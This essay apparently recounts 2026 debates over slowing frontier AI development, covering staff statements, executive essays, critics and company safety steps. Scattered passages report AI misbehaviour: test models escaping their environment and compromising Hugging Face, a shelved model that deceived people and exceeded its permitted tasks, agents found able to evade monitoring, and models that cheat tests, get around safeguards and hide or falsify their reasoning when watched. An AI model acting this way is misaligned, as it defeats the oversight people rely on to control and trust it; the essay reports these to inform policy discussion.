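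The 80% figure is easy to misread as a measure of how much AI speeds up research. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.6 times as fast, because choosing experiments and waiting for results take as long as before. Progress would speed up much more if AI also learned which experiments were worth running. According to Noahpinion, models were improving quickly at this too, though the evidence was less clear than for coding. Researchers call the complete loop, in which each generation of AI designs and trains the next, recursive self-improvement.

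Noahpinion also reported that the length of the software tasks AI could handle was doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. By November 2026 the independent evaluator METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their intended environment and compromised another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic announced less severe incidents about a week later, and both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused some model training. He said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI so that society had time "to harden" against its new abilities. The attack gave people who feared losing control of AI a real case to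 cite, where before they had relied mostly on arguments and laboratory experiments.

### What the staff asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the employees published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The page listed 1,171 names early on, and the think tank IFP later put the number above 1,300.

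The signers asked only for tools to slow automated AI development and did not ask anyone to use them yet, which is a narrower request than the headlines suggested. They did not list the tools, but inspections that could catch a cheating lab or country are the obvious candidate, because they can make restraint the better choice for both sides. IFP later recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

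Tools like these take a long time to build. Suppose it would take two years to negotiate inspections and train the inspectors, but the labs would have only one year's warning that AI research was about to move beyond their control. A government that waited for proof would be a year late. So someone who sees a one-in-five chance of ever needing a slowdown can still reasonably want the inspections ready. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

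This distinction let optimists sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. He said he did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI down, but that having no plan to do so would be "negligent". The OpenAI employee known as roon already favoured saving any pause until AI could help with alignment research, so he could sign without changing his mind.

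Other signers wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the approaching "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

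The senior signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Thezvi noticed that only Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Signing was therefore safe for most employees, so a signature is weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation.

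### Nate Soares objects to the wording

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, responded to the statement clause by clause in a text that thezvi reproduces. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. The signers opened by writing that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts actually disagreed about whether AI had a 2 to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a 90% chance. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once.

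He also disliked the signers' phrase "emerging risks". An ordinary reader would think of hacking incidents like the one in July, while some of the signers meant machines that copy themselves, build their own factories and crowd people out. He found the terms "security measures" and "oversight" worse, because he thought neither would hold back a self-improving superintelligence.

Thezvi agreed about the opening sentence but defended the ambiguity. He argued that a blunter statement would have lost signatures, and that this one was close to the strongest that so many important people would sign. He is probably right about the signatures, since Ball and Carroll could hardly have agreed on a probability of extinction. But because the wording was vague, a senator who read only the statement would not have learned that some signers thought AI might kill everyone. Several lab employees said publicly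 in September that it might.

### Pachocki, Coxon and Hubinger

Pachocki published the essay "An Alien Mind" on 6 September. He wrote that he became alarmed in mid-2023, when an early OpenAI project on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, convinced him that he would live to see machines much smarter than people. He and a colleague spent that night at the office wondering how to alert others. Three years later he had "a strong expectation" that the speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

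Pachocki's technical argument was that the methods for keeping AI under control are falling behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Pachocki separates an AI that pursues the goal it has been given from an AI that cares about the right things. If a charity tells an AI to raise more money, one with only the goal may find that frightening lonely pensioners works well, while one with good values would refuse to do it. A lab can train an AI on thousands of such cases, but the good behaviour must also carry over to situations nobody thought to include. Pachocki regards this as the fundamental difficulty.

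OpenAI had also invested heavily in reading the steps that reasoning models write out, to catch bad plans early. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less effective. He promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary, but said governments would have to help enforce common safety standards, including across borders. His main remaining argument for scaling was that defenders would need strong AI against attackers who had it.

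He also hoped that AI systems would do much of the alignment research, which is in tension with slowing down. Mowshowitz points out that an automated alignment researcher is very similar to an automated AI researcher, so a lab that builds one has nearly built the other. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI had put this work ahead of making its models better at mathematics. On the day his essay appeared, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Pachocki could be sincere in asking the whole industry to slow down while OpenAI kept moving fast in the meantime, but his essay is not evidence that OpenAI's research had slowed.

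Two days later Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote on X, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives softened this in the press to sound sensible. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that his first post had 172 million views within about a week.

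Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to make his warning. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at the company for four months, and employees must stay six months before they keep any shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His charge of irresponsibility was therefore mostly about taking part in the race and where he expected it to lead. He thought that stopping the race might eventually take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*.

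Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. By Hubinger's estimate, a year of research that removed a tenth of the danger would pass the break-even test for waiting, even assuming that AI would prevent every death and ignoring future generations.

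Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, though both feared extinction and neither thought the problem solved. People in their position disagree mainly about whether a careful researcher does more good inside a lab that is racing or outside it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had decided years earlier that it was better to be inside. Hubinger's post is better evidence of what some staff believed than the July statement is, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had no commercial reason to want investors to read the post.

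### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on the morning of Saturday 12 September. Amodei still believed AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He explained that he felt the urgency because his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years earlier. He then wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

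He gave two reasons. He said AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because AI was helping to build it, and he was worried by the attack on Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he reasoned that more capable models with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months they might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every lab to behave as if the incident had been its own.

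By pacing he did not mean halting. Labs would keep training models but would take enough time to align them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
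2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve unchecked. Some of this needs government help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that those governments comply.

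The rest of the plan depends most on the evaluators, because nobody can tell from outside whether a lab has slowed down. A person inside could see that managers had halved the testing period or started a large training run early. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But Federal Reserve supervisors found problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 and did not make the bank fix them in time. Evaluators who can only report problems would depend on somebody else to act.

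Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act on their own to any great extent. He compared studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The imaginary engineer Tomas makes the same argument for a pause. Amodei's case against the 2023 pause also leaves out the other half of the proposal, which was to write safety rules and find auditors to check them. That work did not require a strong model, and three years later the labs' own staff were asking for similar tools.

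More time would also help people outside the labs. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) observe that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

### How much time the American lead can buy

Amodei wrote that if China did not also slow down, democracies should slow by no more than their companies' lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

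If democracies slow down alone, they can gain only as much time for safety work as they are ahead before they lose their lead. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese labs carry on as before. The gap closes by half a month every month, so it is gone after 16 months. The Americans have then made eight months' worth of progress and gained eight months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of full speed, the gap closes in less than 11 months, but they still gain eight.

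Amodei wanted a year or two, but the lead over Chinese labs was probably shorter. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had written that Chinese labs' models were "not far behind" in intelligence, although democracies had far more computing power.

The calculation changes if Chinese labs slow down too. Some of their progress comes from studying American models, so they might fall to three-quarters of their usual speed once there were fewer new American models to study. The gap would then last 32 months, and the Americans would gain 16 months. Restrictions on chips also slow Chinese labs. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

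China's government dismissed the plan, as Stan's title indicates. That response was predictable, and it shows that the plan's steps conflict. Withholding chips gives democracies more time to slow down together, but it also gives China a reason to distrust any global agreement they propose afterwards.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also criticized the plan. He agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. A slowdown that kept every lab in its current place would suit the leader. However, Amodei also asked governments to make the other labs accept evaluators, so he was not relying only on voluntary promises, and Anthropic gained no obvious advantage from letting outsiders in before its rivals did. Karpf's objection applies more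 strongly to the limits on speed, which the companies would help to set.

### Musk, Altman and Hassabis respond

Berkowitz reports that the replies came within nine hours. At 11 a.m. Eastern time, an hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". He also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same employee-like access, in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces in full. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

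Only Altman matched a specific commitment. Musk committed to nothing in his three words, and Hassabis endorsed only a general direction. All of them also had a political reason to speak up. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, members of Congress wanted to be seen acting on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced systems. The executives may have preferred a voluntary slowdown to a compulsory one. But that motive cannot fully explain Amodei's position, because he had signed the July statement and Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism in June, before Congress felt any urgency to act.

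Hassabis had changed least, since he had already argued against haste in 2023, and his reply took back none of his hopes for AI.

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, and his reply to Amodei returned him to that position. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which is true of the July statement but not of the 2023 letter. Musk had thought all along that AI would probably turn out well.

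Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI progress but kept his forecasts about medicine. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" and stressed that AI might not advance as fast as he imagined. By September he wanted limits on the rate of progress. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), opens by restating his hopes for medicine and science.

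Altman had changed his position the most, since his essays of 2024 and 2025 proposed no general slowdown. He had begun to change it by late July, when he told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI. But he did not retract his hopes for the technology in his September reply.

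## September to December 2026: the accelerationist replies and what the companies did

Opponents of a slower pace answered the four chief executives the same weekend. Some said China would not slow down, and others said the companies wanted rules that favoured themselves. Accelerationists also had an older objection, that whoever controls the pace of AI will end up controlling AI.

### The lead over China

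President Trump ruled out a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was leading China, adding "I want to keep it that way" and "whoever wins AI, wins" (Collins, 2026, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, TechRadar). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also argued that America could not pause because China would not. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Dario Amodei's plan by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition".

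This is a stronger objection to a national slowdown than to one company's delay. In November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that American labs were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, but it might be half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. OpenAI and Google keep going while Anthropic waits, so the country loses little or nothing. Few companies volunteer to delay because nearly all of the loss falls on the company that does.

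Trump's government did more than his remarks suggested. Amodei notes that it later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that a White House "Accord on Super Intelligence" encouraged every lab to let in outside evaluators. Neither step slows anyone down, but any inspections would need similar arrangements.

Some people accept that the American lead is short but draw the opposite conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead could last, so only an international agreement will be enough. The group wants American labs to pause research at once to show China that they are serious, and to resume as slowly as they safely can if the talks fail. A failed attempt would use up part of the lead,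 between a quarter and a half of it if the pause lasted three months. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder.

### Sacks dares the labs to go first

David Sacks, who still chaired Trump's council of science advisers, posted his reply late on 12 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted by Berkowitz). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

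According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks argued that the two companies are the frontier, so they can avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. He objected to their request for an antitrust suspension in return, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He also objected to their request for an official approval process, which he said would push aside product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. He questioned the independence of METR, an evaluator that Amodei had named as a possible inspector.

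His advice conflicts with the antitrust law he wanted to keep, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September, six days after his post, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. The case will be hard to win if the subscribers have only those public statements, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by rivals does not by itself suggest a conspiracy. But an actual agreement to limit models would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

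Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver, while Sam Altman thought safety work could start without one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let labs share test results, but it probably would not protect an agreement on how fast to improve their models.

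Sacks has a better point about liability, which Europe is also relying on. Constantin reports that from 9 December, European law treats software as a product whose maker is liable without proof of fault. The threat of lawsuits should make labs fix faults that cause ordinary damage, but it gives them little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than the lab is worth. Amodei argued for both safety laws and liability in November, writing that liability alone is not enough and that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from being sued.

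The best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is a draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn. Mowshowitz, who has often praised the company, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that wanted weaker rules would have written a similar bill. On 30 November, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind on his own or because of the leak.

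Other critics suspected commercial motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the labs might be sincere, but thought they would also benefit from time to deal with the overhangs, or unused abilities, that each new model creates. For instance, customers may need a year to build products around a model, and by then the lab has already replaced it. Both motives are plausible, and neither conflicts with fear of a catastrophe. Altman had postponed OpenAI's share sale, and Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Amodei was very concerned but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's.

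Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in early December, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft asked for limits on frontier AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). In September he had dared the labs to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic had partly done so by December, but he gave it no credit. He could answer that six weeks is not much and that the company was still asking for laws.

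Much of this disagreement is about what "fast" means. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, observed in August that opponents of the July statement wanted progress that was very fast by historical standards but modest compared with what automated AI research might bring. Limits on self-improvement would rarely constrain anyone if these opponents are right about the future, and if they are wrong, progress could be much slower than its maximum and still faster than they had hoped.

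### Who would control the pace

Accelerationists had argued for years that restrictions on AI concentrate power. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, wrote in 2023 that open source was the only way to keep software safe and free of monopoly. Marc Andreessen had warned that large labs would use safety rules to shut out small rivals, and in July 2026 Guillaume Verdon said the greatest danger was a wide gap between one AI developer and the rest. All three spoke before the September call, but their objection also applies to it. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Amodei suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model. An official with that power could use it to favour a friend, and the sudden restrictions of June 2026 had already shown how arbitrary such decisions can be.

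A speed limit could also have the opposite effect, because only the leader has to obey it. Amodei wants the law to require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one. If the leader waits 90 days while a rival three months behind continues at its usual speed, the rival catches up by the end of the wait. This would keep several labs close together at the front, which is much nearer to what Verdon wants than a leader whose models improve themselves without interruption. He could support the speed limit and still oppose giving officials a veto over releases.

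Developers of open-weight models have their own reason for concern. A lab can keep a new model away from its researchers for 90 days, but nobody can enforce the wait once the model's parameters are online, because any other lab can download them and start using the model. The law would therefore have to delay the release. Open developers would lose 90 days of users, while a closed lab could sell access to its model during that time.

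Nvidia and Meta both have an interest in open access to AI. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that labs use, bought Hugging Face for $12.9 billion in early September, according to *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026). Companies that download open models from Hugging Face need chips to run them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though someone who believes that could want either to speed up or to be careful. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had presented wide access as the protection against concentrated power, and he did not join the September call. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, that month. Its chief scientist had signed the July statement asking for tools to pace AI, so the company's staff did not all agree.

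### Can a slower pace be faster?

On 22 September, Venkatesh Rao, who writes about technology and management, tried to win accelerationists over to pacing frontier AI. His thesis in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) was "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapted from a military training maxim. A soldier who hurries to reload fumbles and has to start again, so one who moves smoothly finishes first.

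The maxim is true of AI if haste causes enough interruptions. Suppose a lab at full speed loses three months of each year to accidents, investigations and withdrawn models, and so makes nine months' worth of progress. If it worked at 85% of full speed and lost only one month, it would make more progress, 11 × 0.85 = 9.35 months' worth. If it still lost two months, it would make only 8.5.

The interruptions so far have been shorter than that. Anthropic's strongest models were offline for 19 days in June, and OpenAI skipped one release in the autumn and launched a successor about a month later. If a lab lost one or two months a year to such events, and a slower pace prevented all of them, a slowdown of at most 8 to 17% would be worthwhile, which supports more careful testing but not anything like half speed.

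The thesis is stronger if a bad enough accident could lead governments to freeze AI development for years. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years, although rising costs had already cut orders. Six weeks is about 1.2% of ten years, so if a comparable accident would stop frontier AI for ten years, someone who cares only about speed should accept a six-week delay that lowers the chance of the accident by more than about 1.2 percentage points. An accelerationist who thinks fear of AI is already close to causing a backlash could easily believe that a delay would lower the chance by that much.

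But a freeze would hurt every lab, while a lab that delays to prevent one bears the loss from that delay alone. Each lab would therefore spend too little time on prevention, so the argument supports a common rule better than voluntary restraint. This is awkward for e/acc supporters, whose strongest objection is to common rules.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists reasons people give against a slowdown. One is that faster work now makes progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more than extra time. This argument is sound when labs would otherwise stockpile chips and then use them all at once. It is weaker when AI does the research, because a lab that puts each new model to work immediately gets the next one sooner, and its progress speeds up with each round.

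Rao's thesis also offers little to people like Lifland. If researchers need many years to make superintelligence safe, he would strongly oppose a pace that gets there sooner.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI took the first costly step. In late September, Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI gave up a month of sales of a finished model, which is stronger evidence of concern about safety than an essay. But a company with no fear of catastrophe might also have held the model back, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

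Anthropic announced its own steps on 30 November, a training delay and a new waiting period (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of the delay, which moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights (the model's parameters) better against theft and to improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on the post said that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

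The waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. If a lab makes a new model every six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 33 to 49%. A shorter wait makes sense for a company whose rivals have promised none, and it is a fair indication of how much delay Anthropic will accept on its own.

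Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, to $98.85. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect these steps, including the six weeks, to be expensive for the company.

Both companies kept releasing stronger models, and pacing had not yet shown up in what the public could use. In late September, rahulxyz (2026) pointed to GPT-6 Sol and Luna and to Claude Opus 5.5 in a LessWrong post, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, and advised readers to ignore whatever labs say about risk. That goes too far, because a model released in September was finished or nearly finished before the call, so its release is weak evidence of what the lab changed afterwards. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI, a research group,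 gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on an index that combines many tests, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would have been expected to take about four months, but it took roughly two.

Reporters and rivals can see which models a company releases, but not when a training run would otherwise have started. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic about its six-week delay until an evaluator confirms it. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work.

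In October, METR published the results of the most thorough outside check, of OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested the monitoring for three weeks with deep access to the company's systems. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The evaluators had no power to order changes, but OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its strongest models.

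| Company | What it states | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead; the tests were its own |
| OpenAI | It monitors its internal agents | METR found gaps, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring |
| Anthropic | It delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Only people inside can see the original schedule |
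| Anthropic | It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve others | The trial has barely begun |
| Both | They want to pace the frontier | Their models were still improving quickly in November |

### How to measure pace

Nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of AI development without a way to measure that pace. Leicht complains that everyone talks about pacing but no one knows what it means in practice, which lets opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that would never arrive.

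Computing power is the obvious measure, and lawmakers have already used it. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In a December post on measuring capabilities for pacing, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better methods had driven recent progress more than extra computing power had, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these advanced the frontier, but a law based only on the size of training runs would miss them.

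OpenAI published data on another possible measure, its pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model guesses the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it guesses. The loss is one bit if the model gave the correct piece a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave a probability of one quarter. A lower average loss means a better model. Labs that shared these figures could see one another's progress before any release. But the figures depend on which text the lab tests on, and they leave out everything a model learns in later training, where reasoning models gain much of their ability.

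Larsen and Dean (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, want labs to regularly disclose how they use their chips and auditors to verify it. In the example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a lab spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. Pacing would cut the share for making models more capable to 19% and raise the share for serving customers to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is too little and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

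The proposal fits Kaplan's evidence better than a limit on single training runs would, because he also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. Better methods come from many small experiments, which a cap on research would limit. The proposal also suits the companies, since customers would pay for the chips that researchers give up, and Nvidia would sell just as many. But auditors would have to decide what counts as research. A lab could learn from its conversations with customers, and the example already allows a little training on customers' use.

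### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned in late summer 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November, he wrote that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence had made the world better.

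He believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world and that the company chooses altruistic people, but he argues that their good intentions became a reason to go faster. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and any safety measure that might put it behind needs a very strong justification. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

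Suppose Anthropic's leaders think the risk of catastrophe is 10% if they lead and 15% if a rival does. A safety measure would cut the risk from their own models by half a percentage point but lower their chance of leading by 20 points. By their estimate, the lower chance of leading would add one point of risk (20% of the five-point difference), so they skip the measure, believing this will save lives. If the rival's managers think the same about themselves, they skip theirs too. Neither company becomes more likely to lead, and both companies' models are more dangerous.

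*Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (Yang, 2026), a report for Chinese readers, covers the rest of the letter. Zarkesh gives two examples of compromise at Anthropic. The company had decided to stop promising some customers that it would store none of their data, then reversed the decision. It also loosened a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Futurism reported in February that Anthropic feared that if one developer paused while others moved forward, its safety work would soon be out of date. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's progress pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He adds that it may also have helped China, because Chinese labs train on its models' answers. He also thinks that colleagues explained away rivals' safety efforts, for example by seeing OpenAI's publication of its loss data as more likely a tactic than an offer to cooperate.

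Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic makes up for it through what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often adopt the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example draws rivals into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for better safety. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can still set an example from second place.

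Zarkesh's account is good evidence of how people inside the company reasoned, but weaker evidence of how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic. He acknowledged the evaluators and the delayed training run as real investments in safety. His claim that costly restraint faced a high bar allows for some restraint, so these steps don't refute it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says he heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals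 had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator, and a company can enforce the rule sincerely or because the work embarrassed it. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the three disclosed and whether OpenAI had punished similar disclosures before. Neither side has settled those questions in public.

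Whoever is right, the timing matters because Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees four weeks earlier. Evaluators learn a lot by asking staff what worries them, and staff who aren't sure what they may say will say less. The three researchers wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. A clear written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both OpenAI's secrets and its researchers.

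### Models that staff would not release

On 24 November Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit first. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the report.

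The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and stronger models find more ways to pass by cheating, including by getting around their own safeguards. The strongest models also seem to detect when someone is watching. Some hide their reasoning or write an innocent version for the people who check it. If so, a good test result no longer proves much, and neither does a company's statement that a model passed.

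Two dozen sources cannot establish how many employees agree, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. But these sources had seen things that outsiders had not. Parekh describes one research run at Anthropic that used about 31 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) in 36 hours. The most generous consumer subscription allows roughly a tenth of that in the same period, so someone who judges AI by a $20 chatbot could easily mistake the staff's fear for panic.

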